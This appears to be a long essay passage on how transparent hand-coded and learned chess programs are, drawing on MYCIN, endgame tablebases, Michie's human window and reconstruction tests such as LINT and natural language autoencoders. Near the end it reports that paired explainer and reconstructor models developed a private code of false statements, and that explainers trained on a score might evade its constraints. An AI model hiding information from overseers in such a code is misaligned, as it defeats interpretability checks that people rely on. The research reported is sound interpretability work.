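Some opacity may be harmless. In a conference abstract, Greif offers a "qualified defence of epistemic opacity" in computer modelling, and Greif's paper on the subjects of transparency suggests what the qualification might be. Scientists deliberately leave things out of their models. They accept not knowing some of a model's inner workings, provided that these don't interfere with what the model is supposed to show, but they don't accept not knowing what the model represents. In Boge's terms, a model may be h-opaque within limits but should never be w-opaque.

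This defense applies to many uses of chess programs. A grandmaster preparing an opening needs reliable moves and can ignore how the program found them, whether it is Stockfish or AlphaZero. Grünke also thinks model-opacity does little harm in chess, because players can follow AlphaZero's games and borrow its ideas. But the defense does not help someone who wants to know what AlphaZero has discovered about chess, because that requires knowing what the network represents.

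Greif also points out that computers, including those running hand-coded programs, use the same few basic operations for every task, so the operations alone don't show what a program is about. Greif compares them to the letters of an alphabet, which mean nothing by themselves, whereas a single brushstroke in a picture may already depict something. A single multiplication is not about kings in either Stockfish or AlphaZero. But Stockfish's programmers grouped the operations into terms and named them after things that chess players talk about. People studying AlphaZero have to look for groups of operations that they can name in this way, and there may not be any.

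### Transparent to whom, and about what?

Humphreys defines opacity relative to a person, and what is relevant depends on what that person wants to know. According to Greif, this dependence is central for Zednik and Páez, who tie opacity to particular stakeholders with their own knowledge and aims. Greif also cites Tomsett and colleagues, who believe this dependence is the main reason AI practitioners can't agree on what opacity means.

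Pragmatic accounts of explanation lead to the same difficulty. On these accounts, an explanation succeeds if it answers a particular person's question. "Why did it move the knight?" may mean "why not the bishop?" or "why now?", and a good answer to one can be useless for the other. If transparency works this way too, "AlphaZero is more opaque than Stockfish" is incomplete until we specify who is asking and what they want to know, and no such comparison would be objective.

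*On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser, 2026) defines a process as opaque when the responsible person cannot survey its steps in time. In an earlier post on the philosophy blog Crooked Timber (2026), Schliesser suggests that opacity could be treated as a trade-off between the quality of the output and the effort needed to check it. A process might then be opaque to a player with three minutes on the clock but not to an analyst with three weeks.

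A reader can understand a program in one sense and not in another. Boge and Grünke discuss Johannes Lenhard's distinction between insight and pragmatic understanding. A person has insight into an equation if they can tell how its solutions will behave without solving it, and pragmatic understanding if they can use it to control something. A coach who has worked with Leela for years may have as much pragmatic understanding of it as of Stockfish. But the coach could have insight into Stockfish's classical evaluation, and predict that its score will drop when a king loses its pawn cover, without being able to say why Leela's score drops.

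The usual reply to the objection is that a comparison can specify both the reader and the question. Whether a given child can reach a given shelf is a matter of fact, even though "too high" depends on the child. Similarly, a comparison could specify a reader who can program, plays chess well and has a day to study the code, the weights and a full record of the search. Whether this reader can answer a given question about a program is also a matter of fact, and someone else can check it.

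A reader can identify which considerations went into Stockfish 11's score for a position, but not which went into AlphaZero's. However, it is easier to explain how AlphaZero selects the next line to examine than how Stockfish 11 does. The reader may struggle to explain why either program played a particular move after searching for a minute.

The reply works, but it gives up the claim that one program is more transparent without qualification. That claim would require one program to do at least as well as the other on every reasonable question, and each does better on one of the first two. Anyone who still wants a single verdict has to decide which questions matter most, and that depends on what people want the program for. A developer who has to fix mistakes and a player who wants to learn may reasonably decide differently.

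The choice of reader also affects the comparison. Someone who has written chess programs for twenty years will find Stockfish's pruning rules obvious, and someone who trains networks will feel the same about AlphaZero's loss function. A comparison could require equal training in both, but it is unclear what would count as equal. It can't use the average person, who can read neither program. In the comments on Schliesser's post, one reader asked whether refrigerators and mountain bikes are opaque too, since most people don't know how they work. Another answered that ordinary people's ignorance is irrelevant, and that the test is whether the relevant experts can find out why something failed. That is a sensible way to choose a reader, but it also fixes in advance that the reader will be asking about failures.

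Even for the same reader and question, the answer can change over time. Humphreys's first definition of opacity is relative to a time, and researchers may later know more about networks. Grünke's 2019 comparison would hold permanently only if model-opacity were fundamental, which nobody has shown. Otherwise, it describes what people knew about AlphaZero when Grünke was writing.

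## Can a program be readable and still not explain its moves?

Stockfish's hand-written evaluation is easier to interpret than AlphaZero's network because people named its terms and can say what they meant by them. But players usually want to know why a program made a particular move, and they may not find a usable explanation even when every rule in the program is readable.

### What a printed score explains

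Stockfish has a command that prints the score of a position term by term. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957* (2021) records a small change to this command and gives the output for a sample position. Each side has a queen, two rooks, two bishops and a knight. Black has six pawns to White's five, and it is Black's turn. The classical terms are measured in pawns, and positive numbers favor White.

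| Term | Middlegame | Endgame |
|---|---|---|
| Material | −0.73 | −1.55 |
| Imbalance | −0.21 | −0.17 |
| Pawns | +0.16 | +0.25 |
| Knights | −0.08 | −0.07 |
| Bishops | −0.17 | −0.26 |
| Rooks | +0.04 | 0.00 |
| Queens | +0.27 | +0.07 |
| Mobility | +0.83 | +1.10 |
| King safety | −0.27 | −0.07 |
| Threats | −0.46 | −0.59 |
| Passed pawns | −0.79 | −0.82 |
| Space | +0.37 | 0.00 |
| Winnable | 0.00 | −0.03 |
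| Total | −1.03 | −2.14 |

The classical score is −1.00, so Black is better by about a pawn. A chess player can follow the reasons. Black has an extra pawn and two passed pawns, which no enemy pawn can stop, while White's pieces have more freedom to move. The reader can also calculate from the table that, without the term for passed pawns, the middlegame total would be −0.24, which is nearly level.

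The table is incomplete even as an account of the score. Stockfish blends the two totals, and any blend would lie between −1.03 and −2.14. The printed score is just outside that range, so the program must have made at least one adjustment that the table omits.

The table also contains no moves. Stockfish chooses a move for Black by scoring positions that may lie twenty or more half-moves ahead, and by then captures will have changed most of the numbers. A programmer could make it print the same table for the position at the end of the line it expects. A reader would then know why that position is good for Black, but not why White would allow it. To find that out, the reader has to see White's alternatives at each step, how Black would punish them, and whether White could then defend.

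Most of the tree is missing from the record. When alpha-beta pruning removes a move, as with move A in the earlier example, the record still contains the reply that ruled it out, which is the reason a human player would give. But Stockfish also uses rules of thumb to drop lines that look poor, and for those lines the record may contain only a number that fell below a threshold, with no refutation.

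Players seldom want the whole search tree. One short line and a couple of refutations can fully explain a sacrifice. But Leela, a learned program, can print its expected line too, so this kind of explanation gives the hand-coded program no advantage.

Named terms give the classical evaluation an advantage in explaining its score. The command prints much less for the network, which scores the same position at +1.54. From Black's side, it splits that score into +0.57 for material and −2.12 for everything else. The command also removes each piece except the kings in turn, rescores the position and puts the piece back. By this test, White's queen is worth 12.4 pawns and Black's bishop on e8 only 1.62. The piece values add up to about +16, not +1.54, so they don't break down the score as the classical terms do. The value for Black's pawn on h4 also depends on an impossible position, because removing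 that pawn leaves White's king in check from Black's rook on Black's turn.

The two evaluations differ by two and a half pawns and favor opposite sides. Stockfish plays better with the network, so the network's score is probably more reliable, though one position is weak evidence. If the network's score is right, the classical table shows clearly how the classical evaluation reached a wrong result.

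### MYCIN and the missing reasons

The table doesn't explain why White's extra mobility is worth 0.83 of a pawn instead of half that. Clancey (1982), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, found a similar gap in medicine. The paper is about MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to diagnose infections and recommend drugs. Its knowledge consisted of if-then rules from physicians. According to rule 543, for example, if a patient has bacterial meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, and the patient takes corticosteroids, then there is some evidence for three kinds of bacteria, with weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1.

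MYCIN's designers wanted doctors to be able to question it. When it asked whether a patient was a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defenses, the doctor could type WHY, and the program printed the rule it was trying to apply. If the doctor typed WHY again, it printed the rule that needed the first rule's result. In one of Clancey's examples, three WHY questions lead from the compromised host to a suppressed immune system, then to steroids, and then to the organisms causing the infection.

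Clancey built a tutoring program, GUIDON, to teach medical students with these rules, and was surprised by how little the printed rules helped. One rule forbids giving tetracycline to children under eight. A student can see exactly when MYCIN applies this rule without knowing why it is right. The drug collects in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but neither effect appears in the rule. A doctor who knows the reason also knows when to break the rule, because blackened teeth matter less than an infection that might kill the child.

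The order of MYCIN's questions was just as hard to explain. The program tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, so it might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because rule 535 comes before rule 543. Some of the ordering was deliberate, but nothing in the rules showed which parts were. For example, the rule about alcoholism first checks that the patient is over 17 so that the program doesn't ask whether a child drinks, but in the code this check looks just like medical evidence.

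Clancey argued that a program needs three further kinds of knowledge to explain a rule. *Support* is the justification for the rule, such as tetracycline's effect on teeth. *Structure* is a classification of findings and diseases, for instance into common and unusual causes of meningitis. *Strategy* is a plan for using that classification, such as considering common causes first.

Clancey then wrote a program that supplied some of the support for MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. It related each rule to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the rule about alcoholism, it printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs and makes the patient susceptible to infection. The reader still had to know that the organism in question normally lives in the mouth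 and throat, and that it travels in the blood from the lungs to the membranes around the brain.

Clancey's group rebuilt MYCIN as NEOMYCIN to make its structure and strategy explicit. NEOMYCIN stores diseases in a hierarchy and keeps the strategy in separate, general rules, such as a rule to pursue any unusual causes. The group needed many hours with the original authors to work out what the old rules were for.

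These explanations have no natural end. Justifying the tetracycline rule soon leads to the theory of chemical bonds, and Clancey admits that some of NEOMYCIN's general rules come in an arbitrary order. A reader is satisfied when an explanation reaches something familiar, such as people's dislike of having black teeth. Ten years later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) concluded more broadly that a "glass box" is a relation between a program's design and the practices of a community, not a property of the program by itself.

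When Clancey's group asked the physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians often could not, or gave reasons only slowly and tentatively. MYCIN still diagnosed infections well without those reasons. Stockfish's developers are in a similar position when they keep a bonus because it wins games.

MYCIN also counts in favor of hand-written rules. Clancey could add the missing reasons because the rules already used words such as "alcoholic" and "meningitis", which doctors could connect with what they knew about infections. If MYCIN had used unlabelled weights, he would first have had to find out what they represented. A readable rule is therefore a good starting point for finding an explanation, even if the rule doesn't contain one.

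### Opacity that builds up over time

MYCIN's rules also grew vaguer as people added to them. The term "significance" came to cover both evidence of infection and uncontaminated cultures. This didn't hurt performance, but it made the rules harder to understand and change. In 1982, Clancey thought a better-organized rule language could prevent such drift, but by 1993 had come to see it as inherent in how representations change.

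Philosophers have a similar dispute about large scientific simulations, including the patched climate models that Creel describes. Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argue that such programs become opaque as modelers spend years adding new parts and adjusting them to fit the old ones. Eventually nobody can tell which part made a result good or bad, so scientists can test only the model as a whole.

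Julian Newman blames poor engineering instead. Software engineers have established practices for managing mistakes and keeping programs maintainable. Modelers who patch their code without following these practices take on "technical debt", which leads to more errors and maintenance later. Newman sees no reason to trust a patch just because it has been in a model for decades.

Chess gives each side some support. Lenhard and Winsberg would expect the argument over how much of Stockfish 16's strength came from its network, since developers had spent years fitting the search to the network. NEOMYCIN supports Newman, because its designers separated medical facts from strategy after the two had become tangled. Stockfish's developers can also test their changes in games, while climate modelers have only one real climate to compare with. But those games measure only how well the program plays, so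 they can't show whether anyone can still follow its code.

Good engineering can help a developer find a bug or change one part of a program without breaking another, but it can't make the search tree small enough to read or supply reasons that the programmers never had. The moves of a chess program with very little code can be as hard to explain as those of one that has been patched for decades.

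### Perfect answers from a tablebase

An endgame tablebase stores the correct result for every position with a given small set of pieces, often with the best move. To build one, a program works backwards from checkmate. It first marks every checkmate as a loss for the side to move. It then marks a position as a win if any move leads to a marked loss for the opponent, and as a loss if every legal move leads to a marked win for the opponent. It repeats this until it finds nothing new to mark, and the remaining positions are draws. Tables now exist for all endings with up to seven pieces, including the kings.

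Such a table is completely specified. Anyone can check an entry by looking up the positions one move away. The table also gives the exact result of any alternative move, which no other chess program can do reliably.

A readable program may still not give a player a usable reason for its moves. *The Creative Computer* (Michie, 1984) describes a table that Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories presented at a conference in Toronto in 1977. It covered about four million positions with king and queen against king and rook, an ending that the queen's side wins with few exceptions. Thompson invited two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, to try to win with the queen against the table's defense. They failed again and again, although every position they faced was winning. Players learn never to separate the rook from its king, but the table's moves repeatedly did so. When the masters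 wanted to know the strategy behind the defense, the only answer was that the moves were in the table.

Berliner and Day were experts, yet they couldn't work out how to beat the table's defense even after facing it many times. Still, two players at one conference can't show that the table contains no ideas a person could learn. Michie himself thought that big tables might push scientists to find theories that explain them.

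### Michie's human window

Programs for the same ending can trade memory against calculation, and Michie, a British pioneer of AI research, put Thompson's table at one end of that range. The table needs four million entries but only one look-up per move. At the other end, a program that searches ahead needs little memory, but its tree may contain a million positions, or a hundred million. Michie thought the table gives a person too little information and the tree far too much. Between them is a narrow band, the "human window", where both the memory and the calculation are on a human scale.

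van Emden and Vellino, in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, describe the window as the overlap of two ranges. A program is human-intelligible if people can understand how its method leads to the goal, and human-executable if a person could carry it out, which is close to what Lipton calls simulatability. A full search is intelligible, since it consists of little more than the rules of chess and the idea that what is good for one player is bad for the other, but nobody can carry it out. The table has the opposite problem. Anyone could look up a move in a copy printed like a telephone directory, but the entry wouldn't explain the move.

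They suggest two designs that could fit in the window. One groups positions by recognizable features and pairs each group with a move. The other divides the ending into stages, each with its own goal, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board. The program then searches only as far as the next goal. With $b$ possible moves at each turn, a win $d$ half-moves away takes a tree of about $b^d$ positions, but $k$ equal stages take only about

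$$k\,b^{d/k}$$

If there are ten possible moves at each turn and the win takes twelve half-moves, the full tree has a trillion positions. Splitting the win into three stages of four half-moves reduces this to about 30,000. That is still too many to check by hand, but the stages give the program a goal that a player can recognize, and finer stages or better rules would shrink the search further.

Neither a complete lookup table nor a complete search is possible for the whole game of chess. Van Emden and Vellino use an estimate of $10^{50}$ legal positions, so a table with ten bytes per position would take up $10^{51}$ bytes. A program that searched every line to the end of the game might need only about 10,000 bytes of code, but it would never finish. All strong chess programs therefore combine stored knowledge with calculation, though this doesn't put them in the human window.

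Deep Blue relied mainly on calculation, though it also had stored openings and endgame tables. It examined 100 to 200 million positions per second, or at least 18 billion in three minutes. People could understand the features its programmers had chosen and the principle of its search, but no one could work through the search itself.

A chess program from 2024 is harder to classify. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to play without search. It had 270 million weights and learned from 10 million games, using Stockfish 16's estimates of how good each move was. It predicted the result of each legal move and played the one with the best prediction. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster strength, though Lichess ratings aren't directly comparable with official ones.

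The transformer needs far less memory than a table of all chess positions and examines far fewer positions than Deep Blue, so it belongs somewhere in the middle of Michie's scale. But it is outside the human window, because nobody could do its hundreds of millions of multiplications by hand and its weights have no labels. A moderate balance between memory and calculation is not enough to make a program understandable. Van Emden and Vellino acknowledge that it isn't clear how to put neural networks on the same scale as conventional programs.

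Removing search does not make the moves easier to explain either. Stockfish's tree is too big to read, but it contains lines that show how the opponent might reply. The transformer calculates no such lines. If a player asks why it ranked a knight move above a bishop move, it can output only a predicted result for each. To find a refutation of the bishop move, the player would have to search for one, perhaps with Stockfish.

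The classical Stockfish could probably be brought close to the window by limiting its search to one move. A patient reader could then compare the thirty or so printed tables and see why one move scored highest. But the program would play much worse, because it would miss even simple replies. Michie accepted that transparency would reduce performance, and thought the loss worthwhile in systems that people have to supervise. One of his examples is a Dutch steel mill that installed automatic controls in 1975. Its output fell, partly because the operators didn't understand the control programs and intervened too late. Michie was content with a black box for simpler tasks.

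Michie also praised MYCIN because it could answer questions about how it had reached a conclusion, though he thought such systems were only a start. GUIDON's students, for example, could read the tetracycline rule and apply it by hand, but they couldn't find the reason for it. A program that is human-executable and written in familiar words still needs to include the justification for its rules.

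The window may not separate hand-coded from learned chess programs of equal superhuman strength, because every such program so far has relied on more calculation than a person can follow. Nobody has proved that this is unavoidable. Van Emden and Vellino imagine a grandmaster-level program inside the window that could persuade a human grandmaster to change a move by giving reasons for a better one.

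## Can transparency be measured by reconstructing decisions?

Reconstructing decisions can measure transparency, but only for a particular reader, set of positions and length of explanation. If the reader can reproduce a program's decisions from an explanation, the explanation contains enough information to determine them, and an experimenter can count how often the reader's decisions match the program's. A high count doesn't prove that the explanation gives the program's real reasons. Longer explanations can also change which of two programs ranks as more transparent.

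### Four ways to reproduce a decision

There are four ways to reproduce a chess program's move. Someone can run the program again on the same position, work through its calculations by hand, build a new player from an explanation in words, or study the program and then predict its choices in new positions.

Checking whether a program repeats its move when rerun cannot distinguish hand-coded systems from learned ones. Stockfish 11 returns the same move when given the same position, settings and search limit, and so does Leela, because its saved weights are as fixed as Stockfish's code. A deliberately scrambled program would also repeat its moves.

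Parallel search can stop either program from replaying a decision exactly. Small timing differences between Stockfish's threads can change its search and therefore its move. Leela's moves can also vary because graphics cards round their sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, which matters when two moves are almost level. An operator can usually restore exact replay by using one thread and stopping after a fixed number of positions. Stockfish on 44 threads might therefore fail a replay test that Leela passes on one thread, but the cause would be the number of threads, not rules or weights. Replay is still useful because developers struggle to find the cause of a mistake they can't reproduce.

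Lipton calls a program simulatable if a person can work through its calculations by hand, and both programs fail that test once search is included. The other two tests are more promising because they depend on what a reader can learn from a program.

### Explaining a program and rebuilding it

*Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023) is the most direct attempt to measure transparency by reconstruction. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and a programmatic policy is one written as code, often by another program. Researchers often call such policies interpretable because people can read them, but rarely check whether anyone understands them. For example, *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) presents readable rules for assigning factory jobs and calls them more interpretable than neural policies,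 but leaves studies with people to future work.

Bashir and colleagues replaced the human reader with GPT-4, a large language model. One copy of the model, the explainer, reads a program and describes it in plain English. Another copy, the reconstructor, sees only that description and a guide to the programming language, and writes a new program. The LINT score (for "LLM-based interpretability") is the average agreement between the originals and the rebuilt programs:

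$$\mathrm{LINT}(\Pi,B)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\pi\in\Pi}B\big(\pi,\;\mathcal{L}_r(\mathcal{L}_e(\pi,G,C),\,G)\big)$$

$\Pi$ is a set of $n$ programs, $\mathcal{L}_e$ is the explainer, $\mathcal{L}_r$ is the reconstructor, and $G$ is the guide to the language. $B$ scores how similarly two programs behave, usually from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical). Because a language model's output varies, the reconstructor makes five attempts and only the best one counts.

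$C$ stands for the constraints on the explanation. The explainer must write at a high level, without going through the code line by line or using programming jargon, though it may include numbers. A third copy of GPT-4 checks for jargon and requests a new explanation if it finds any. Without these constraints, the explainer could dictate the program to the reconstructor. In an example from Bashir and colleagues, the explainer describes a neural network's layers and copies out every weight, and the reconstructor rebuilds the network perfectly although neither has understood it.

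The first experiment used ten small programming tasks in C, such as computing factorials, sorting a list and playing tic-tac-toe. Each task had an ordinary program and an obfuscated one, written to be as hard to read as possible. The obfuscated programs had all won prizes in a contest for unreadable code. The ordinary programs scored 1.0 and the obfuscated ones 0.0.

The result is clear, but the test was easy. GPT-4 could write a factorial program without help, so an explanation only had to identify the task. In chess, the description "a program that plays well" identifies the task but barely helps predict which moves the program will choose.

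The second experiment is closer to chess. It uses MicroRTS, a simple strategy game in which two players gather resources, build and fight. Bashir and colleagues tested 20 programs that a computer had written by playing against itself and 10 that people had written. They then made harder versions by adding lines that didn't change the programs' behavior. They added 10 or 23 lines to the machine-written programs and 38 or 71 to the human-written ones.

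| Agreement with the original | No added lines | Fewer added lines | More added lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written: same action | 0.945 | 0.866 | 0.732 |
| Machine-written: same match result | 0.840 | 0.705 | 0.490 |
| Human-written: same action | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Human-written: same match result | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

A third measure, which compared the units each player built and the resources it collected, showed the same pattern.

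Even a different program picked at random from the machine-written set chose the same action as the original 73 percent of the time, largely because every program spends many turns collecting resources. Programs rebuilt from explanations of the original programs clearly did better. With the most added lines, however, the rebuilt programs chose the original's action no more often than a random substitute did, and matched the original's results less often. GPT-4 also did poorly when asked to write a good player without any explanation, so the explanations did carry information about the particular program.

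The human-written programs scored higher, but this doesn't show that people write more transparent programs. Their programs were in Java, a common language that GPT-4 handled well, while the others were in a small language made for the game. The human-written programs also came from a public collection that may have been in GPT-4's training data.

The useless lines are a questionable stand-in for opacity. They don't change the reason for any decision, and a reader who noticed that they did nothing could delete them. The falling scores may therefore partly measure how well GPT-4 spots dead code. In Stockfish's evaluation, by contrast, nearly every line does something, and the difficulty lies in how the lines work together.

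One published example shows how much an explainer can add. The program contains only instructions to train units, build, harvest and attack. GPT-4's explanation calls the Workers the backbone of the army and describes a barracks near the enemy as a forward base. These purposes are plausible, but GPT-4 supplied them from its own knowledge of such games, much as Clancey had to add the medical reasons that MYCIN's rules left out. The rebuilt program also gave training Workers a different formal priority. It still behaved like the original because, at the start of a match, the player can't afford or carry out the competing instructions.

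Bashir and colleagues acknowledge several limits. A program may score well because the language model has more knowledge of the game than a beginner, yet be obscure to the people who need to understand it. A clear program may also score poorly if the model lacks relevant knowledge, for instance of the programming language. They advise against training programs to maximize the score, because the explainer might learn to get around the constraints, and they still regard studies with people as the best evidence.

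### The same idea applied to neural networks

LINT could not score a network such as Leela's without changes, because its constraints rule out the list of weights, which is the only complete description anyone has. The closest published method, the natural language autoencoder, explains and rebuilds a network's internal state at one moment, not a whole player. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2026.

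It uses two adapted copies of a language model. One turns an activation, the list of numbers that a layer produces at some point in a text, into a few phrases of English. The other turns the English back into numbers. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers $\hat{h}$ are close to the original numbers $h$, and users judge the result by the share of the variation that survives:

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

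Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation, so a reader who ignored the explanation and always answered with the average would score 0. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) reports scores of about 0.6 to 0.8 for three of Anthropic's Claude models.

The explanations can contain real information. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which a language model had to infer facts such as the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. The model did better with the explanations of its own activations than with the essay itself for almost all of 32 phrasings of the question.

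However, an explanation can score high even if its details are unreliable. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, took explanations with a reconstruction score of 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and changed 1,517 specific claims in them one at a time. Only about 2 percent of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. This figure understates how many claims matter, because the method often failed to detect even a topic that was certainly present. Still, the score seems to depend mainly on the general subject, so an explanation could get a particular fact wrong and score almost as high.

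Dingeto also ran small artificial tests where the true content was known. In all five runs with standard training, the two models developed a private code, in which one made false statements that only the other could turn back into the right numbers. The coded statements were nearly useless to an independently trained model, while true statements kept their value. LINT's explainer and reconstructor don't train together, so they have less opportunity to develop such a code. But anyone who trained an explainer to raise its LINT score would need to test it with a reconstructor that wasn't used in the training.

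### Can people use what they have read?

Tests with people go back to Michie's 1988 distinction between three standards for machine learning, another of his ideas. A weak learner improves with more data, a strong learner also states what it has learned in symbols, and an ultra-strong learner teaches it to people, who then perform better than they would after studying the data alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that the last standard should be a central goal for AI systems that do science, because it lets experimenters test understanding.

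In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) defined a program's comprehensibility to a group of people as the average accuracy with which they can apply it to new cases after studying it briefly, without looking at it again. This resembles a school reading test, in which pupils read a passage and then answer questions about it.

In the main experiment, 22 students tried to work out from examples which pairs of substances in an invented chemistry would react in a certain way. The hidden rule had the same structure as "X is a grandparent of Y". Only one student found it. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on new cases, and 5.24 after reading the rules that a learning program had found. Practice might explain some of the gain, but a separate group that saw the rules straight away averaged 4.33, so most of the gain probably came from the rules. All the students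 knew Prolog, the language the rules were written in.

An earlier experiment in the same paper tested 78 students on short programs about family relationships, some with ordinary names such as "father" and some with meaningless labels. The ordinary names made the programs easier to understand. Students who could say what a program computed also scored higher on questions about it. For the "ancestor" program, those who named it correctly averaged 5.75 out of 7, while those who named it wrongly averaged 3.08. This supports the view that the named terms in Stockfish's classical evaluation help a reader, although the programs tested had at most eight rules.

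Explanations can also do harm. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, taught people the Island Game, which is noughts and crosses in disguise. Players claim territories and win with three on one island or three with the same resource. A program learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves, and half of the participants saw explanations based on them. The measure was

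$$E_{ex}=C_{ex}-C$$

where $C_{ex}$ is the accuracy of people who studied the explanations and $C$ is the accuracy of people who studied only examples. In the main comparison, with 29 people in each group, the explanations helped with wins in two moves and made no difference to wins in one. With wins in three moves, people played worse after reading them.

The rule for winning in two moves is short. The player makes a move that creates two open pairs and leaves the opponent with none, so the opponent can block only one of them. The rule for three moves applies that rule again after two further steps, and takes seven clauses to write out. Ai and colleagues suggest that an explanation helps only inside a "cognitive window", meaning that it must be short enough to learn and take less effort to apply than solving the problem directly. This is close to Michie's human window, but the evidence for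 it comes from people's answers. That evidence is limited, since the comparison left out people who began very well or very badly, and earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect.

People can also choose well without being able to explain their choices. The students who saw the explanations later had to explain some of their own moves. In positions with a win in three, 74 percent of these moves were correct, but none of the students described the strategy well. A test of predictions alone would give them credit for understanding that they couldn't put into words.

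A program's score can also depend on the order in which people are taught. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022), people without a programming background learned merge sort, which sorts a list by merging smaller sorted lists. They did better when they learned merging first, and those who also saw explanations adapted their own methods more successfully.

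LINT uses a language model as the reader, and a later trial gives a reason to check any LINT ranking against human readers. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, had language models write explanations of how to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. On tasks from the group's earlier studies, three language models, two of which had also written explanations, rated the model-written explanations above the handmade ones. But in a trial with 144 people, those who read the circuit explanations did no better than those who taught themselves. Short explanations by experts seemed to help people who had started well, though this came from an exploratory analysis of part of the sample. The trial doesn't refute LINT, because rating an explanation is a different task from rebuilding a program with it.

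None of these experiments quite measures how well a person understands Stockfish. In the Island Game, the learned rules are correct, so predicting the program's move is the same as choosing the best one. Stockfish and Leela sometimes play inferior moves, and a reader who understood either program should be able to predict some of those too. A student whose chess improves after reading about Stockfish may not have learned much about how it chooses moves.

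Prediction is also a hard test for short programs. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025) examined programs that language models had helped to evolve for packing items into as few bins as possible. The researchers who developed some of these programs had described them as interpretable. But the study found that nobody could have told from the code of two of the programs that they would beat the standard rule, which puts each item in the fullest bin with room for it. Researchers came to understand one of the two by watching what it did, which is also how people study AlphaZero.

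### What a high score can hide

The simplest way to cheat on a reconstruction test is to copy the system. If explanations could be any length, one that listed all of Leela's weights or reproduced Stockfish's code would allow a perfect reconstruction and score 1.0. The test would then be no better than running the programs again.

LINT's constraints only partly solve this problem. They allow numbers, so an explainer could in principle put the weights into ordinary sentences without jargon. A length limit is harder to evade, because the 2020 Stockfish network has about 10.5 million weights and a thousand-word explanation has room for perhaps a few hundred of them.

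A length limit needs two further conditions. The reader must not have a copy of the original, because otherwise "Leela, as it played in the 2019 final" would be a perfect explanation in eight words. There must also be a limit on how much the reader may calculate, because a short recipe can produce a perfect copy that nobody understands. The rules for building an endgame tablebase fit into a paragraph, and a programmer could use them to recover the exact result of every position, yet two International Masters couldn't work out how to beat the finished table. AlphaZero's training method also fits into a few pages, and repeating it with the same starting weights, random choices and arithmetic would reproduce AlphaZero.

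But under a strict limit on calculation, no reader could reproduce either program's search. One solution is to give the reader a working search program and ask them to rebuild only the evaluation function. This would suit the two versions of Stockfish 16, which share a search, but the test would then not measure how hard the search is to follow.

Even a copy that matches every move may work differently from the original. Minimax with alpha-beta pruning chooses a move of the same value as minimax without it, but skips much of the tree. If both programs break ties in the same way, no list of their moves can show which method was used. Two programs can also make the same move for different reasons. One may put a rook on an open file because its evaluation gives a bonus for open files, and another because its search has found an attack there.

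Šekrst and Geld make the same objection to natural language autoencoders. A description can contain enough information to identify an internal state without being right about what that state does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds that training does not require an explanation to rule out rival accounts.

A better test is to change the program and ask readers to predict what it will do. In an experiment that Šekrst and Geld describe, researchers asked a language model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they suppressed an internal feature that seemed to stand for Texas and put in one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. In chess, an experimenter could tell readers that the open-file bonus is now zero and ask which moves will change. Readers who had matched the program's rook moves could answer only if they also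 had the right reason for them.

### Agreement in the positions that matter

A few disagreements between a rebuilt program and the original may be harmless, or they may include every position that decides a game. LINT's results are some evidence that they can matter, since the rebuilt versions of the machine-written programs chose the same action as the originals about 94 percent of the time but produced the same match result only 84 percent of the time.

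*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies a more extreme case. A code world model is a program, written by a language model, that reproduces the rules of a game so that a search program can plan with it. Developers usually accept such a model if it gives the right result for every move in a sample of randomly played games. Aguilar Martín used a chess variant on a 5-by-5 board with an extra rule that the player with more pieces wins if both generals, the equivalent of kings, survive for 100 half-moves. This rule decides about 2.5 percent of random games but roughly half of games between competent players.

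A model without the extra rule can pass the check perfectly, because the sample may contain no game that the rule decides. If the rule decides a random game with probability $r$, the chance that $N$ games all miss it is

$$(1-r)^N$$

With $r = 0.0253$ and 40 games, this is about 36 percent. A player that planned without the rule scored 40.4 percent against one that planned with it, compared with 49.5 percent when both planned with it. Yet the faulty model was right about at least 98 percent of the positions that its own search visited.

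Aguilar Martín also built a game called Beacon to show how severe this problem can be. A player has to work out hidden facts from what it observes. The faulty version made no mistakes in 8,156 checks on random games, but lost every game it played. Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a game by a competent player exposed four errors. Beacon shows that the failure is possible, but not that it is common. The game is artificial, and Aguilar Martín found no such gap between checks and play in several small games whose rules were complete.

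For a chess program, the test positions should therefore come from games between strong players and include enough critical ones. An experimenter could also weight each disagreement by the difference in quality between the two moves, so that missing a winning sacrifice counts far more than choosing a different but equally good move in a quiet position. The weights would have to come from a strong program, preferably not one of the two under test. Two strong players will both recapture a queen, so the experimenter should also subtract the agreement that a reader would achieve with no explanation.

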